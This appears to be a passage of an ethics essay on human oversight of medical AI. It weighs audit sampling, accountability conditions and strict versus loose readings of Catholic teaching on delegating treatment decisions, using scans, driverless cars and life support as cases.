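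Tests like these would help settle the dispute over the strong form of the objection, because they would show how a machine performs without a doctor checking it. They would have to take place in many kinds of clinic. Price cites a program that detected pneumonia on X-rays well in the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital's surroundings. Small hospitals often lack the staff to find such a fault.

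Monitoring is the weakest part of the plan. Price (2026) writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that medical AI's errors often go unnoticed. Even clear injuries to patients aren't always reported to the FDA, and regular reporting doesn't cover problems such as worse results for one group of patients.

A large enough audit can find some of these problems. Suppose an update to the program in the invented region doubles its dangerous misses from 7 to 14 per 1,000 scans. With 200,000 scans a year, the update would cause about 117 extra misses and about six deaths a month. The table shows how many misses auditors would expect to find each month in random samples of two sizes.

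| Share of scans audited | Scans audited a month | Misses before the update | Misses after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 167 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 1,667 | 11.7 | 23.3 |

With the small sample, the fault could go unnoticed for many months. The larger one would usually reveal it within a month or two, and the hospital would still avoid nine-tenths of the reviews. But these figures hold only if the auditors find every miss. Radiologists in the region miss 10 in 1,000 when they work alone, so an audit by one radiologist would overlook some of the program's mistakes. The hospital would need several readers for each audited scan, or have to wait and see which patients fell ill.

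### What the person who answers for a system needs

An audit helps only if someone can act on its findings. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set out four conditions for effective human oversight in a 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine*. As Duke Health summarises them, people need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. The researchers want hospitals to provide for these conditions from when they buy a system until they retire it.

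The conditions also help show whether someone who answers for a whole system controls it. Suppose a head of radiology is responsible for a program that clears scans without review. She needs to know its error rates, including those for different groups of patients, and needs paid time to study the audits. She must be allowed to stop the program without asking the supplier or the finance department. She also needs radiologists who can read the scans once it stops. If the hospital has dismissed them, she can't use her authority to switch the program off without leaving patients undiagnosed.

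A hospital that drops the check may therefore have to keep enough radiologists to bring it back, which reduces the savings. The radiologists would also need regular practice, and the audits could provide some of it.

Patients need some control as well. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) argues that they should be able to find out who is answerable for an important AI-assisted decision, ask for a person to reconsider it, and obtain a remedy if it causes avoidable harm. European data-protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions, as *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* explains. Reviewing cases on request takes far less of doctors' time than reviewing every case. But *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) points out that a right to refuse AI is meaningful only if patients have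 a reasonable alternative, and in the poor district there may be none.

### Who decides, or who answers

The non-delegation teaching, read strictly, requires a person to decide each patient's treatment, but a looser reading requires only that people be responsible for the system that decides.

The wording of paragraph 74 in the Vatican's note favours the strict reading. It reserves to human beings both decisions about treatment and responsibility for them. If human responsibility for the result were enough, the Vatican departments would not have needed to mention the decisions separately. The paragraph also concerns health workers who use their skill on behalf of the patients entrusted to them, which describes a doctor at a bedside better than a manager who approves software.

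There is a good moral reason for the strict reading too. A manager who sets a threshold decides about a type of patient, so she can't take account of what each patient wants, while a doctor who decides about one patient at least has the chance to. One man would rather risk a clot than bleed again, and one woman wants to be well enough for her daughter's wedding next month.

Defenders of the strict reading may add that responsibility is clearer when a doctor decides, because designers, regulators and hospitals can otherwise blame one another. This argument is less persuasive, because the doctor is easy to identify but may not be the one at fault. *Beyond Automation* (2026) argues that regulators shouldn't assign responsibility simply by adding a human signature at the end of a process that an algorithm has run.

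Other parts of the same note support the looser reading. In paragraph 46, the Vatican departments write that people who follow AI's results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated", which implies that people can delegate some power and stay responsible for it. In paragraph 44, they call for accountability at each stage of a decision. The Vatican's congress statement also accepts that an error may be entirely the fault of a hospital or an AI company.

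Its defenders can also argue that people may exercise more judgment by overseeing a system than by checking every case. Approving 200,000 scans a year at ten seconds each takes doctors about 556 hours. In the same time, they could spend 100 seconds on each scan in a random tenth and perhaps find a pattern of mistakes that nobody would have noticed one scan at a time. Since reviewers often miss a machine's errors, the strict reading can lead doctors to approve all 200,000 scans while exercising very little judgment.

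However, the looser reading could become too easy to satisfy. A company might pay compensation out of its insurance, change nothing, and claim that it had answered for the deaths its program caused. Paragraph 47 of the note rules this out by treating responsibility as care for others. Answering for a system in that sense would require particular people to meet the four conditions and be prepared to stop the system when it did harm.

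The strict reading of paragraph 74 is more convincing, because paragraphs 44 and 46 concern AI in general, and a specific rule about patients' treatment normally limits such general statements. But a Catholic can follow the strict reading for treatment and the looser one elsewhere. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy reserved no type of decision to humans, and Daly's norms for Catholic hospitals forbid delegating moral responsibility, so both leave more room for the looser reading in medicine too.

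### A screening scan

Suppose a breast-screening programme lets software clear the least suspicious mammograms and sends the rest to radiologists. The strict reading forbids this only if clearing a scan counts as a decision about treatment, which paragraph 74 leaves unclear. A doctor would still decide on treatment together with each woman who was treated.

The argument for Spine AI only partly applies to mammograms. A patient with back pain sees a clinician after the scan, whatever the program finds. A woman whose mammogram the software clears may get only a letter, with no clinician to catch a cancer the software missed. A right to request human review would help few of the women with missed cancers, because a woman who feels well and has just had good news has little reason to ask.

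The looser reading would allow the arrangement if the screening programme could find its mistakes in some other way. It could audit a large sample of cleared scans and count the cancers that appeared before the next screening round. It could also set a stricter threshold for the software to clear a scan. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (2026) describes a design for prostate scans in which the software rules out disease only when the scan is clear enough, and radiologists take the uncertain cases. This protects patients when the software's errors fall mostly among the scans it rates as uncertain, but it doesn't help a man whose tumour the software misses with high confidence.

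### A driverless car

Nobody can apply the strict reading literally to a driverless car, because no person could approve each turn and swerve in time. The closest equivalent is to require a human driver, but judging by Waymo's record, that would probably increase the number of serious injuries on city streets. The moral reason for the strict reading is also weak here, because a driver who brakes for a pedestrian reacts in a fraction of a second and knows nothing about the pedestrian's hopes or fears.

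The looser reading fits self-driving cars well. The company chooses the streets, tests the cars and answers for crashes, and a regulator can stop it from operating. Monitoring is also easier than in medicine, because people usually notice a crash at once, while a missed tumour may stay hidden for years.

In the case of Austin's school buses, one of the four conditions was missing. Someone did answer for the driverless cars in a general sense. The school district knew most about the danger and had time to count the citations, but it had no authority to keep the cars away while pupils were getting on and off. A city that accepted the looser reading could give a school district the power to suspend driverless cars near its buses at those hours.

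### A decision to stop life support

Suppose a man has been unconscious on a ventilator for three weeks since his heart stopped, and a program estimates that he has a 1% chance of waking up. On the strict reading, his doctors and family may use the estimate but must decide themselves whether to stop the ventilator. If the looser reading had no further limits, a hospital could adopt a rule to turn off ventilators whenever the estimate falls below 2%, publish the rule and answer for the consequences.

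Most people would find such a rule appalling, but some objections to it are better than others. An audit could hardly show that the program had been wrong about this man, because he would die once the ventilator stopped. This undermines the monitoring that the looser reading depends on. But a doctor's forecast is just as hard to prove wrong, so whoever decides should be cautious, and the difficulty is no special reason to prefer a human.

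A better objection is that predicting whether a patient will wake up doesn't settle whether to continue treatment. In Catholic moral theology, that decision depends on the treatment's benefits and burdens for this patient. He may have wanted every chance, however small, or have dreaded living this way. Researchers can measure how often a program is wrong about who wakes up, but they have no similar error rate for the decision to stop treatment. The outcome objection's first premise therefore applies only to the prediction.

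Pope Leo XIV writes more broadly in his encyclical that people may not entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* reports his reason, which is that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. The rule comes from his chapter on war, so applying it to a hospital goes beyond its context. Catholic teaching also doesn't treat stopping a disproportionate treatment as killing. Still, his reasons apply at least as well to a patient as to an enemy soldier.

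The pope's rule can't apply to every irreversible decision, or it would forbid a driverless car to swerve. It makes more sense for decisions that people have time to consider. A hospital might face 100 decisions like this one in a year, and doctors could spend two hours with the family on each, or 200 hours in all. Requiring a person to decide need not cause many deaths either, since the doctors can still use the program's forecast and may keep treating a patient they would otherwise have given up on.

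The hospital's motives also matter. In paragraph 75, the Vatican rejects using AI to decide who gets treatment when the decision is based mainly on economic or efficiency measures. A rule that took beds from some patients to give them to others with better odds would come close to this, even if it saved more lives overall.

The looser reading can accommodate these objections, because the people responsible for a system must first decide where it may act. A hospital that decided this carefully could let a program measure the spine, and perhaps clear a mammogram, but would leave the decision about the ventilator to the man's doctors and family.
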